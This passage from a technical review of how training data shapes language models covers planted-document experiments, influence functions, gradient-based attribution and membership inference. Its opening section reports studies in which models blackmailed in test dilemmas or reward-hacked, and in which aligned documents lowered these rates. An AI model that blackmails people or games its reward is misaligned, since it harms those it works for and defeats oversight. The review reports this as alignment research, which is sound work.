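| Good behaviour in dilemmas like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with ethical reasons explained | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice conversations, unlike in the test, the user faces the dilemma and the AI takes no actions. The model trained on them also did best on a separate automated audit. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. When the researchers did not have Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), the rate was 19%.

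Kutasov and colleagues also planted a mixture of texts about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In another test, they put models trained with and without such documents through reinforcement learning, and the benefit remained. But the comparison models in these tests skipped the document stage instead of training on other documents. They say they don't know which features of the stories matter, and that any stories of kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

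Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues also report failures of this kind. Training on dilemmas close to the test lowered the test score without reducing misalignment on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in a test scenario had a name other than Claude, and models trained on the constitution gave different answers about "Claude's" beliefs than about their own.

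The best result is also probably slightly inflated, because the researchers tried many versions of their data on the same dilemmas, and the version that scores best in such a comparison usually benefits from some luck. The separate audit makes it unlikely that luck explains the whole result.

Other experiments had results between these two extremes. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on liberal or conservative conversations. The models' views shifted less on questions further from the training topics, but the training still affected their results on a test of gender bias. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they should behave, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could end up with different values depending on the documents. Planted documents may therefore affect models partly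 by changing what they learn from later examples.

### How many runs does a conclusion rest on?

For questions about a model's conduct, the sample is the number of training runs. Suppose an experimenter trains 2n models, randomly chooses n of them to receive the documents, and finds that every treated model scores higher than every control. If the documents had no effect, and there were no ties, the chance of this result would be

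n! × n! / (2n)!

That is 1 in 2 with one model in each group, 1 in 20 with three, and 1 in 70 with four.

Tice and colleagues did one run per condition and say they didn't have the resources to repeat runs with different seeds. Their error bars show how much the score varied between eight versions of the prompt, not between runs. The drop from 45% to 9% is probably far too large to come from variation between runs. But such variation could easily explain the 2-point difference between planting aligned documents throughout and planting them at the end, as well as the drop of 2 to 4 points in average benchmark scores after adding aligned documents.

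Slocum and colleagues trained a separate model for each of 24 facts, so their study has more replication than it first seems. The variation they report between facts includes the variation between runs. Their average is therefore fairly reliable for facts like the ones they chose, but a surprising result for one fact may be due to the fact or to the run. Hu and colleagues tried their documents on several models. The "always" documents increased hacking in all but one model, and the "never" documents reduced it in all but one, which was a different model.

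The studies by Hu et al. and Tice et al. have the best-matched documents, since each includes two sets on the same subject with opposite messages. None of the main studies chose its propositions at random. That would be easy for facts about subjects like cakes and golfers, but harder for descriptions of an AI's character, because there are far fewer to choose from.

### Fine-tuning as a substitute for pretraining

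In a fine-tuning run by Slocum and colleagues, 40,000 documents, half the total, were about one claim. Scattered through the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining, those documents would be about 148 million tokens apart on average. Chang and colleagues estimated that gains from repeated mentions stop accumulating when the mentions are 105 billion tokens apart, a far larger gap, so a model might well learn the claim. But a claim with only 100 mentions would appear every 59 billion tokens on average. By the same extrapolation, less than a tenth of the gain from one mention would remain by the next.

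The scattered documents would also be mixed with others that contradict them. Most web pages about cakes give the usual temperature, whereas the fine-tuning documents are all consistent with one another and come after the model has been trained on web pages. Slocum and colleagues started from a model that had already gone through post-training, and they tested their models without further training after fine-tuning. A fact learned in pretraining has to last through post-training. Hu and colleagues, who trained on their documents before post-training, warn that grouping so many of them at the end of pretraining makes the facts artificially prominent.

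Traces of that prominence remain inside the model. Slocum and colleagues compared a small Qwen model's internal activations before and after fine-tuning on planted documents alone. Even on ordinary web text unrelated to the planted fact, the differences pointed to that fact. Adding ordinary text to the training data reduced this effect, but a tool that finds planted beliefs in fine-tuned models may still fail on beliefs from pretraining. Researchers could test how far the two settings differ by training models on the same documents at the same dose, concentrated at the end for some models and scattered through pretraining for others. The timing runs by Tice and colleagues come closest to this test, but those runs also varied the dose.

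## Observational methods that trace behaviour to training data

Observational attribution starts from something a finished model does, such as giving a strange answer or favouring one company, and works back to the training data that may have caused it. Researchers who plant texts have to decide before training what they want to find out, but observational attribution can address behaviours that nobody thought to investigate in advance.

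### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Its inputs are the finished model, the training example and a number that describes the behaviour, such as the log-likelihood of an answer. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, give the classic formula:

score of example i = ∇f(θ) · H⁻¹ · ∇Lᵢ(θ)

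Here θ stands for the finished parameters, f for the behaviour and Lᵢ for the loss on example i. The last term is the gradient of that loss, which measures how much the loss changes as each parameter changes. H is the curvature matrix, or Hessian, which measures how sharply the average training loss rises when the parameters move. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of H gives a shift in the parameters, which is small where the average loss rises steeply. The first term converts that shift into a change in behaviour. Dividing the score by the number of training examples gives the predicted change if the example were removed.

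In an invented case, a model has one parameter θ, its estimate of how many minutes a loaf takes to bake. The training examples are 20, 40 and 90 minutes, and the loss on an example y is ½(θ − y)², so training sets θ to the average, 50. The behaviour is the model's estimate for baking two loaves one after the other, 2θ, which is 100 minutes. For the 90-minute loaf, the three terms are 2, 1 and 50 − 90 = −40, so the score is −80. Dividing by the number of training examples, three, gives a predicted change of −26.7 minutes if that loaf is removed. Retraining on the other two loaves gives θ = 30 and an estimate of 60 minutes, so the true change is −40 minutes.

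The prediction is too small because the formula extrapolates from a tiny change in the example's weight, but the example is a third of the data. With a thousand examples, the error in this model would be only 0.1%.

Lesci and colleagues list three conditions for the approximation to be accurate: the loss is strictly convex (it has a single valley), the curvature matrix is positive-definite, and training has reached the minimum. Language models typically meet none of them. The matrix is also far too big to compute, with 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters, so every practical version of the method approximates it.

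### Comparing gradients in large models

If the gradients of a training passage and an answer point the same way, a training step on the passage should make the answer more probable. Methods for large models build on this idea. One of them, TRAK, treats the model as linear near its final parameters and compresses each gradient with a random matrix, which roughly preserves how well any two gradients line up. It then applies an influence formula for logistic regression, a simple model for which such formulas work well. Finally, it averages the scores over several models trained on random parts of the data and sets small scores to zero. Training several models is impractical for pretraining, but checkpoints from one run can be used instead.

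TrackStar needs only one model. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (a different group from the Chang and colleagues who planted the passages about Mars) applied it to a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages of its training data in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024). For each passage, they computed the gradient of the loss, divided each entry by its typical size, and compressed the result to a list of 65,536 numbers. They then reduced the weight of directions that most questions of the same type share, and scaled the list to length 1. Each passage's score is the dot product of its list with the answer's list.

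Without the scaling, long passages come up for every question because their gradients are large. TRAK, which omits this step, did reasonably well at picking out a supporting sentence from about 300 candidates, but it almost never ranked one near the top when searching 19.6 million sentences.

TrackStar ranks passages but does not measure their effects in nats. It also assumes that gradients at the final checkpoint reflect the effect a passage had when the model trained on it. This is doubtful for facts the model learned early, because the gradient for a fact is small once the model predicts it well. For the model's correct prediction that the Munich Symphony Orchestra is German, the top-ranked passage was a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra.

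The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes, and computing them takes roughly as much calculation as training on the corpus once. After that, each new question needs little computation. A planted experiment also needs about one training run if a suitable control model exists, but it can't be used to answer new questions about unplanted text.

### Text search and co-occurrence counts

A simpler approach is to search the training data for text that states the fact. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks passages by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight, and does not use the model. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues compared BM25 with TrackStar on about 5,400 facts. They checked whether the top ten passages included one that supports the fact. They then trained the finished model for a single step on each retrieved passage and measured the change in the probability of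 the correct answer.

| Method | Supporting passage in top ten | Average gain in probability, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Text embeddings | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| Gradients without scaling to length 1 | 1.5% | 0.04 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 |

Text search was much better at finding passages that state a fact, while TrackStar found passages that had a larger effect on the finished model when it was trained on them for one step. Many of TrackStar's passages support an answer only indirectly. For the death of Alemayehu Shumye in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a professor whose first name is also Alemayehu, and the model may have guessed the city from the name. However, training a finished model on a passage for one step doesn't show how the passage affected it during pretraining, when the model knew less.

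Both kinds of method can help explain a mistake. In one case, the model placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom, but the answer key listed Australia. TrackStar's top passage described the Victoria Park in London. The question was ambiguous, and the model's answer was reasonable.

In co-occurrence analysis, researchers count the training passages that mention both parts of a fact, such as Carleton College and the United States, and plot the model's accuracy against that count. The curve estimates an association. Reading it as the effect of repetition requires assuming that common and rare facts don't differ in any other way that matters. They usually differ in the variety of text about them, and also in how easy they are to guess. "English", for example, is a good guess for almost anyone's language. A passage can also mention both parts of a fact without stating how they are related. Experimenters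 who assign doses at random avoid these problems, but counting requires only an index and a search.

### Retraining on random subsets

Two further methods are often grouped with attribution but are really experiments, because they randomize which examples each model trains on. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained 300,000 small image classifiers, each on a random half of the same 50,000 pictures. For each test picture, they fitted a linear regression:

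predicted output = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where xᵢ is 1 if picture i was in the training data and 0 if it wasn't. The weight wᵢ estimates the average effect of including picture i alongside a random selection of the others. This assumes that effects roughly add up, and for these classifiers the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average results of new models. At 40,000 models a day on a machine with eight processors, the training took about a week. That is feasible because each classifier trained in 17 seconds.

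*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* used the same design with far fewer models: 400 for each dataset, each with about 112 million parameters and a random quarter of two million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and absent from about 300. Comparing the two groups' accuracy on the document itself gives its memorization. Comparing their accuracy on some other text gives the document's influence on that text:

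influence of x on y = average accuracy on y (models trained on x) − average accuracy on y (other models)

In effect, every document is a planted item, and the researchers get an estimate for each one instead of an average over thousands. But they need hundreds of training runs, while Hubble's basic comparison needs two. These models also went through their data 60 times, so they probably memorized much more than a model that sees most documents once.

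The standard test for attribution methods is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers train models on many random subsets of the data and record how each model behaves. They then predict each model's behaviour by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in its subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual behaviours. It is 1 if the method puts the subsets in the right order and about 0 if it does no better than chance.

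Because the score depends only on order, it can miss errors in size. If removing three groups of examples raises the loss by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, a method that predicts 0.01, 0.03 and 0.02 gets a perfect score, although every prediction is ten times too small. Random subsets also test typical removals, so a method that does well on them could still be wrong about a particular document.

### Differentiating through the training run

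An influence function uses only the model at the end of training. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) accounts for every step of the run. It gives each training example a weight of 1 and computes the derivative of the final behaviour with respect to each weight, working backwards from the last update to the first. The predicted effect of removing a set of examples is minus the sum of their derivatives. Unlike an influence function, this method does not require the loss to have a single minimum or the model to have converged.

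With 1% of the training data removed, the linear datamodeling score was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for a fine-tuned language model with 2 billion parameters. Earlier methods scored about 0.25 on the image classifier and no better than chance on the language model. The method's predictions became less accurate as the researchers removed more data, as expected, because it extrapolates from small changes.

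MAGIC estimates how one particular training run would have turned out with different training data but the same starting parameters and data order. It assumes that training is smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights changes the derivatives only slightly. Many standard training set-ups are not smooth, so researchers may have to alter them first. The calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and must be repeated for each behaviour. It estimates the effect of every training example on that behaviour. A planting experiment covers only a few chosen texts, but researchers can test their effect on as many behaviours as they like.

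Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to reduce the computation needed to trace many behaviours at once. A single backward calculation can measure a weighted mixture of behaviours, so they estimated the individual effects from a limited number of mixtures. This greatly reduced accuracy. For 500 predictions of a fine-tuned language model, the score was 0.39 with 50 backward calculations and 0.55 with 100, compared with 0.995 with all 500.

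Long training runs are a more basic obstacle. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 86 million parameters from scratch on web text and arithmetic. As they worked backwards through the training steps, the derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step. Even 0.4% growth multiplies it by about 10⁵³ over 30,518 steps, and 45% of the scores overflowed the computer's number format. Capping the derivative made the scores finite but not accurate. The linear datamodeling score was 0.17 in one run and 0.22 in another, neither distinguishable from chance.

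The method worked well over windows of 100 steps, with scores of 0.86 to 0.99 in a slightly larger model. However, over such a short window it can estimate only a text's immediate effect on the model, and the forgetting curves show how much can change afterwards. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) reports a similar limit for approximate methods that follow the training run. The errors of these methods depend mainly on the learning rate and the length of the run.

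Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues also found that the ranking of individual blocks of text hardly carried over from one run to another. When they changed the seed, batch size or optimizer, the rank correlation was at most 0.09. Patterns by type of data did carry over, with worked examples and simple arithmetic facts over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks in every run. A ranking that is correct for one model can therefore be almost useless for predicting which documents would matter if the developer trained again.

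Reinforcement learning breaks these methods' shared assumption that removing one training example would leave the rest of the data unchanged. Suppose a model tries one style of answer, receives a reward, and so uses that style more often. Without that first reward, it would have produced different answers later and trained on those. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, proves that replaying the recorded data without one observation cannot in general reveal that observation's full effect, and gives an example in which the replayed and true effects have opposite signs. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of documents about reward hacking by running reinforcement learning separately on each model.

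### Natural experiments with the order of the data

Developers usually shuffle their training data, so chance decides when a model trains on each text, even if nobody intended an experiment. Lesci and colleagues use this to measure memorization in models that already exist. Their method, difference-in-differences, comes from econometrics, where researchers use it to compare, for example, regions before and after a change in the law. For texts that the model trained on at step g, the effect at a later checkpoint c is

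effect = [Y(trained texts, c) − Y(trained texts, g − 1)] − [Y(held-out texts, c) − Y(held-out texts, g − 1)]

where Y is the average log-likelihood. Suppose the trained texts go from −2.50 to −2.40 nats per token and the held-out texts from −2.60 to −2.54. The trained texts gained 0.10, but 0.06 of that is general improvement, which leaves an effect of 0.04. Banaei and colleagues also subtracted twice, but they used a control model where Lesci and colleagues use an earlier checkpoint.

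The method mainly assumes parallel trends, meaning that if the model had not trained on the trained texts, it would have improved on them as much on average as on the held-out ones. Random order makes this plausible. The held-out texts can be harder, as long as the model improves on them at the same rate. The method also assumes that a text has no effect before the model trains on it.

Lesci and colleagues applied this method to Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using 14,300 training texts, 2,000 held-out texts and 96 points in training. The immediate effect was largest early in the run, and it rose and fell with the learning rate. The remaining effect levelled off, on average, after about 25,000 steps. At the end of the first pass through the data, the model had retained the most recent texts best, and many earlier groups of texts no longer showed a significant effect.

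This agrees with Hubble's timing runs and extends their result from heavily repeated items to deduplicated text. But each group contained only about 100 texts, so a small remaining effect could have gone undetected. The checkpoints were also 1,000 steps apart, so the "immediate" effect already includes some forgetting.

The method requires no training, only saved checkpoints, the order of the training data and enough computing to score the texts. Few developers publish both the checkpoints and the data order. The method also estimates only how a group of texts affects the model's predictions of those same texts, and can't show which document led a model to give a particular answer.

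In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the order of the training data to test whether one model derives from another. Later training partly overwrites earlier training, much as new writing covers the erased text on a palimpsest, so a language model tends to give a higher likelihood to texts from late in its training run. They take a sample of the original model's training texts, compute their log-likelihoods under the suspect model, and calculate the rank correlation between these and the texts' positions in the original run. If the suspect model has no connection with that run and the developer shuffled the data, any correlation is due to chance.

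The correlations are only between about 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample makes them detectable. With a million texts, chance produces correlations of around 0.001, so a correlation of 0.01 would be ten standard errors from zero. Subtracting the log-likelihoods of an unrelated model removes much of the difference in difficulty between texts and reduces the number of queries needed about tenfold. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, and for all but six, the probability of getting so strong a correlation by chance was at most about one in 100 million. They also found strong evidence that one widely used Pythia model had trained on the version of its data with duplicates, contrary to its documentation.

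The palimpsest test works on data that nobody altered, whereas a developer who wanted similar evidence from canaries would have to add them before training. The test assumes that the training data was shuffled, and its power depends on late texts having a larger effect than early ones. It should therefore be weaker for a stage like the mid-training in the twin experiment, where a falling learning rate nearly cancelled the advantage of late texts. The correlation is evidence about the whole run and doesn't identify any particular text that the model memorized.

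Detecting a text's source is harder without access to the model that wrote it. One version of the test looks for phrases that the text shares with different parts of the training data. It needed a 1.4-terabyte index and several hundred thousand tokens of output. Another version needed only a few hundred tokens, but it requires repeating the last part of training on reshuffled data, so it is not purely observational.

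### What is attribution for?

Researchers disagree about what these methods should be used for. Copyright owners want to know what a text contributed to an existing model, while developers want to know what to put in the next one. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that the developers' use deserves more attention, and that a list of influential documents is the wrong output for it. The low correlations in *MathaMAGICal* suggest that such a list applies only to the training run it came from. Developers could instead turn a property of the documents, such as the way they explain a calculation, into a rule for choosing new data.

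The effects of removing a document, giving it slightly more weight, and replacing the whole mixture of data are easy to confuse, but an estimate of one does not tell us the others. A document's effect can also change during training. One that helped a model learn to add may be useless once the model can add, and one that did nothing early on may help later, when the model has the skills to use it.

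Coalson and colleagues (2025) used influence functions to find the sources of toxic language in a small model. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores did not distinguish toxic passages from common function words and isolated odd tokens in harmless text. When the researchers scored individual tokens instead and penalized the toxic clusters during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10.

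This is a good argument for choosing the right unit of text, but it doesn't show that attribution was worth the resources it used. Matlin and colleagues point out that a lightweight classifier for toxic words might have done as well, and that the successful rule was tested only on the same collection of text. They report no new experiments, and say their position fails if rules derived from attribution don't beat simpler ways of selecting data when both use the same total resources, including those used to find the rules.

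They propose using attribution only to suggest which property of the training data might matter, not to identify causes. A controlled change to the data then tests the suggestion. One way to do this would be to randomly plant documents with and without that property.

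## Checking attribution and membership claims against planted data

If an observational method has found the documents that cause a behaviour, removing them should change the behaviour. Nadkarni and colleagues tested this for co-occurrence, using documents that mention both terms of a fact, such as Greece and Athens.

The researchers used early stretches of OLMo 2 training, each 150 or 500 steps long, in models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. For each stretch, they selected the facts that the model first answered correctly at the end of the stretch and still answered correctly thousands of steps later. They then returned to the checkpoint at the start of the stretch, replaced the documents that mentioned both terms of a fact with unrelated ones from the next stretch, and trained again with everything else unchanged. They ran each version five times because even identical runs gave slightly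 different results.

### Removing the documents that mention a fact

Accuracy on the selected facts fell, but it stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the baseline, the score for always giving the most common answer to that type of question. The documents that mentioned both terms therefore helped the model learn these facts, but they were not the only cause. The model may have learned part of each fact from earlier documents, which the researchers left in place, or pieced it together from several documents that each mentioned only one term.

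The learning disappeared completely only when they replaced every document that mentioned either term. This intervention was much less targeted, replacing 17 to 44% of the documents, compared with 0.5 to 4.7% when they replaced only those in which the terms co-occurred. The result shows that the learning depended on something in those documents, but it doesn't identify what that was.

Nadkarni and colleagues replaced documents that mention both terms, rather than choosing documents at random. The replacement still caused the difference between the runs, since nothing else changed except random noise. But documents that mention both terms also differ from the rest in other ways. In one stretch, they made up 2.9% of the documents and 6.1% of the tokens, so they were about twice as long as average. General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, because accuracy on other facts barely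 changed. Accuracy also fell by a similar amount when the replacement documents stated the same kind of fact about other subjects. In a stronger design, researchers would flip a coin for each fact to decide whether to remove its documents, and use the facts whose documents remain as controls.

The gender bias experiment made a narrower change, swapping only the pronouns in documents that mention certain professions. This altered at most 0.7% of the tokens. The bias fell in both models, although each test used only 18 to 91 pairs of sentences.

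### Removing and adding documents found by search

Exam questions can rarely be reduced to two terms, so the researchers searched for matching documents with BM25, which matches words, and DPR, which compares numerical representations of texts. They replaced the 1,000 highest-ranked documents for each question. In the reverse test, they took questions that the model would normally learn one stretch of training later and moved the matching documents earlier. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with retraining on the original data.

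| Model | Test | BM25 documents removed | DPR documents removed | BM25 documents added | DPR documents added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | MMLU | −13.8 | −3.8 | +7.8 | +0.7 |
| 1B | OpenBookQA | −18.5 | −10.7 | +7.5 | −1.6 |
| 1B | SciQ | −41.5 | −30.4 | +26.7 | +13.9 |
| 7B | MMLU | −38.0 | −27.7 | +40.1 | +18.3 |
| 7B | OpenBookQA | −12.7 | −8.0 | +19.6 | +10.4 |
| 7B | SciQ | −30.0 | −25.6 | +47.5 | +37.7 |

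Removing documents always lowered accuracy, and adding them raised it in all but one case, but neither effect was complete. After the BM25 documents were removed, accuracy was still 20 to 49 points above the baseline, and after they were added, it reached only 23 to 59%. The OpenBookQA figures for removal are rough because they come from about 50 questions, so a single question changes accuracy by about 2 points.

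BM25 had a larger effect than DPR throughout, but this doesn't prove that it ranks documents better. For SciQ and the smaller model, the BM25 intervention also removed more text, because the BM25 documents contained 18.9% of the tokens in the stretch and the DPR documents contained 10.3%.

Many of the replaced documents did not state the answer. In a sample of the highest-ranked ones, GPT-5 classified between 10 and 61% as containing enough information to answer the question, depending on the test and the search method, and between 40 and 92% as at least on the right topic.

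The comparison with repeated runs also prevented a serious error. The researchers had selected questions that the original run answered correctly, but repeated runs on the same data answered only 78 to 90% of them correctly. If the researchers had compared the altered runs with the original 100%, they would have attributed a drop of 10 to 22 points to the missing documents, even though it occurred with no documents removed.

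### Can attribution methods find the source of an invented fact?

In the first tests, text search did better than gradient-based methods, which should have an advantage because they use the model itself. Akyürek and colleagues found in 2022 that BM25, a text search method, was better than influence methods at retrieving the documents that support a fact, and the TrackStar study found the same in 2024. *DATE-LM* (2025), however, found that attribution methods beat BM25 when the correct labels were consistently replaced with wrong ones, so that the question and its source no longer shared the words that would link them.

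These benchmarks differ in too many ways to show what caused the disagreement. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, therefore changed one property of the data at a time. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, for example that a made-up function always returns the same value. Each of 50 facts appeared in 1 to 50 differently worded documents, and they asked the model about it in a format that none of those documents used. If a fact has 50 documents, an attribution method's score is the share of them that it ranks in its top 50.

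TRAK scored about 0.9 with one document per fact but less than 0.1 with 50. EK-FAC, an influence function that approximates the curvature matrix differently, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient-based methods, including TrackStar, stayed below 0.35 throughout. TRAK's score also fell to nearly zero when the researchers added distractors, documents that look like the test question but describe an irrelevant function. BM25 did well throughout, but the made-up function names are ideal search terms, and few real facts contain such distinctive words.

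*DataDignity* (2026) uses invented encyclopedia articles and scores methods more leniently. Its model trains on several versions of each article, and a method succeeds if any version appears among its top results. A method that finds one source and misses the others could therefore do well on this test and badly on the one by Yu and colleagues.

### A small gradient where the answer is

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the loss. If the model gives a token probability p, the gradient of the usual loss is

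∇(−log p) = (1 − p) × ∇(−log[p / (1 − p)])

The second gradient is the gradient of the negative log-odds. It points in the same direction as the first but does not shrink as the model becomes certain. Suppose a document states a fact that the model has learned, so that the answer token has a probability of 0.99, while a random name elsewhere in the document has a probability of 0.2. The usual loss multiplies each token's log-odds gradient by 1 − p, which is 0.01 for the answer and 0.8 for the name, so it gives the name 80 times as much weight relative to the answer as the log-odds would. Averaging over the whole document dilutes the few useful tokens further.

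The researchers tried two remedies on the simplest method, which takes the dot product of two gradients. With 50 documents per fact and distractors, it scored 0.01. Counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the score to 0.30, switching to log-odds raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00.

A better score on this test means that a method is better at finding documents that state the fact, but those documents didn't necessarily influence the model. So they also removed the highest-ranked documents from the benchmark by Akyürek and colleagues and retrained. Removing the documents TRAK ranked highest reduced factual accuracy by 8% with the usual loss and by 40% with log-odds. For EK-FAC, combining log-odds with token selection increased the drop from 30% to 46%. Here most of the improvement came from log-odds, and selecting tokens made little difference.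 The right number of tokens seems to vary with the data, and a developer who doesn't already know the sources has no obvious way to choose it.

### Why the most influential document may not state the fact

Even a perfect attribution method could give a low score to a document that states the planted fact. Suppose a model learns a fact if it trains on at least 10 of the 50 documents that state it. Removing any one document changes nothing, so each has zero influence individually, even though the model knows the fact only because of the 50 together. A method that correctly predicts the effect of removing one document would then fail a test that requires it to identify all 50.

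Documents can also help a model state a fact they don't contain. In the experiments by Jang and colleagues, earlier training on other capitals in five forms enabled a model to retrieve new capitals from list-style prompts. The earlier documents contained none of the new facts, but the model could not have given those answers without them, so an attribution method should score them highly.

Unlike ranking documents by topic or wording, removing them and retraining can show whether an attribution is correct, at least for the set removed.

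### When the source and the effect disagree

*From Behavior to Provenance* (Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) compares an example's origin, its attribution score and the effect of removing it. The models studied make predictions from tables of data and train on artificial tasks, so the program that generates each task can record how it was made. Some tasks have missing values, for example, and others contain a shortcut, a misleading correlation that makes the answer easy to guess.

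The researchers trained small models on 5,000 such tasks and tested them on 22 real datasets. They measured performance by AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Removing the 5% of tasks with the highest influence scores and retraining lowered the average AUC by 0.013. Removing a random 5% lowered it by 0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over four random choices, and removing the lowest-scoring 5% raised it by 0.003. The scores therefore seem to be informative, though four random removals give only a rough estimate of the noise. Removing the highest-scoring 10% did no more harm than removing 5%, lowering the average AUC by 0.012, compared with 0.004 for a random 10%.

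They then looked at behaviour that depends on shortcuts. TracIn, which compares gradients at several checkpoints, was better at picking out shortcut tasks. These were 1.81 times as common in its top 5% as in the whole collection, compared with 1.60 times for the influence function. But when the researchers removed only shortcut tasks, removing the influence function's top choices did 0.030 more damage than removing random ones, compared with 0.023 for TracIn's. That difference is small and may be noise, but the recorded origin of a task still doesn't show how much the model learned from it, so a method can retrieve the right kind of example without finding the ones that most affected the model.

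### Detecting a single document

Membership inference is narrower than attribution because it tests only whether a text was in the training data, not how the text affected the model. Many benchmarks for it compare texts published before and after the model's cutoff date. Banaei and colleagues cite work showing that a classifier with no access to the model can beat the published methods on such benchmarks because the older and newer texts differ.

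Their own 4,832 pairs remove this advantage, since they flipped a coin to choose which of two equally difficult documents to plant. They tested seven standard statistics that use only the model being tested, such as the average log-likelihood or the average over the least likely tokens. The AUC ranged from 0.517 to 0.566. These statistics mainly measure how surprising a text is, and the researchers had matched the documents in each pair on this measure.

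The alternative is to subtract the document's log-likelihood under a second model that didn't train on it. The table shows how much the results depend on the choice of that model. The third column gives the share of planted documents detected at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of held-out partners, and the last column gives the number of pairs needed to detect training on a whole collection.

| Comparison model | AUC | Detected | Pairs needed |
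|---|---|---|---|
| None (best of seven statistics) | 0.566 | 1.6% | – |
| Checkpoint from before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| Official run with the data in another order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| Control model | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |

Nobody outside an experiment has the control model. The third row is closer to what an outsider could achieve, but only if the developer has published the training recipe and the exact data mixture.

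The AUC of 0.767 looks useful and the 3.8% does not because a single exposure shifts nearly all documents a little instead of shifting a few a lot. The scores of the held-out partners had a standard deviation of 0.0286 nats per token. If those scores were normally distributed, a threshold that flagged only 1% of the partners would be about 0.067 above their average. That distance is three times the training effect of 0.0221, so most planted documents score well below the threshold.

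The share of the test's flags that are correct also depends on the share of planted documents in the pool. Suppose an investigator screens 100,000 documents, of which 200 were in the training data. The test would flag about 8 of those 200 and about 998 of the others, so more than 99% of its flags would be wrong. If half the pool had been in the training data, 79% of the flags would be correct.

With a separate threshold for each type of document, the control model detected 52% of StackExchange posts but only 5.5% of arXiv papers. Scoring more text helps only up to a point. The AUC for arXiv papers rose from 0.587 with 16 tokens to 0.726 with 4,096, and scoring the rest of the paper added almost nothing. By then, the noise from individual tokens has mostly averaged out, and more text from the same paper can't reduce the remaining variation between papers. Dividing each document's score by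 an estimate of its token noise raised overall detection from 3.8% to 8.8%, but the researchers added that analysis after fixing their protocol.

Repetition helps more. In Hubble, log-likelihood without a comparison model barely distinguished book passages planted once from withheld ones, much as in the twin experiment, but it separated them almost perfectly at a dose of 64. Even good detection may not support an accusation if few of the candidates were in the training data. At a dose of 8, Banaei and colleagues detected most of the planted papers, but if 0.2% of the pool had been planted, only 13% of the flagged papers would be planted ones.

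### Why thirteen pairs are enough for a collection

Averaging over many documents reduces the variation that makes a single document hard to detect. Let d be the average difference within pairs divided by its standard deviation. Here d is 0.0221 / 0.0309, or about 0.71. The standard deviation of an average over n pairs is smaller by a factor of √n, so the average lies about d√n standard errors from zero.

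A one-sided test at the 5% level requires a result at least 1.645 standard errors above zero. To pass that bar 80% of the time, the expected result has to be another 0.842 standard errors higher. The number of pairs must therefore satisfy

n ≥ ((1.645 + 0.842) / d)² = (2.487 / 0.71)² ≈ 12.3

which rounds up to 13. When Banaei and colleagues repeatedly drew 13 of their real pairs, the test succeeded 81% of the time, so the bell-curve approximation works well here. The same formula gives 21 pairs for the model after post-training, where d had fallen to 0.55.

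The small number depends on having held-out partners. The researchers also compared 13 arXiv papers with StackExchange posts, none of which they had planted. More than 99.9% of the time, the test wrongly concluded that the papers had been in the training data, because spillover from the planted papers had made arXiv text more predictable. Adding documents makes this mistake more likely, because averaging reduces random variation but not the systematic difference between the two sources.

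A publisher that suspects a model was trained on its articles would need similar articles that were certainly not in the training data for comparison. Articles published after the model's training ended would qualify, but using them brings back the problem of comparing texts from different dates.

### Completing text the model never trained on

A language model may complete a passage word for word without having been explicitly trained on it, so recitation does not prove membership, though it looks like much stronger evidence than a shift in log-likelihood. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* by removing recited passages from the training data and training again from scratch.

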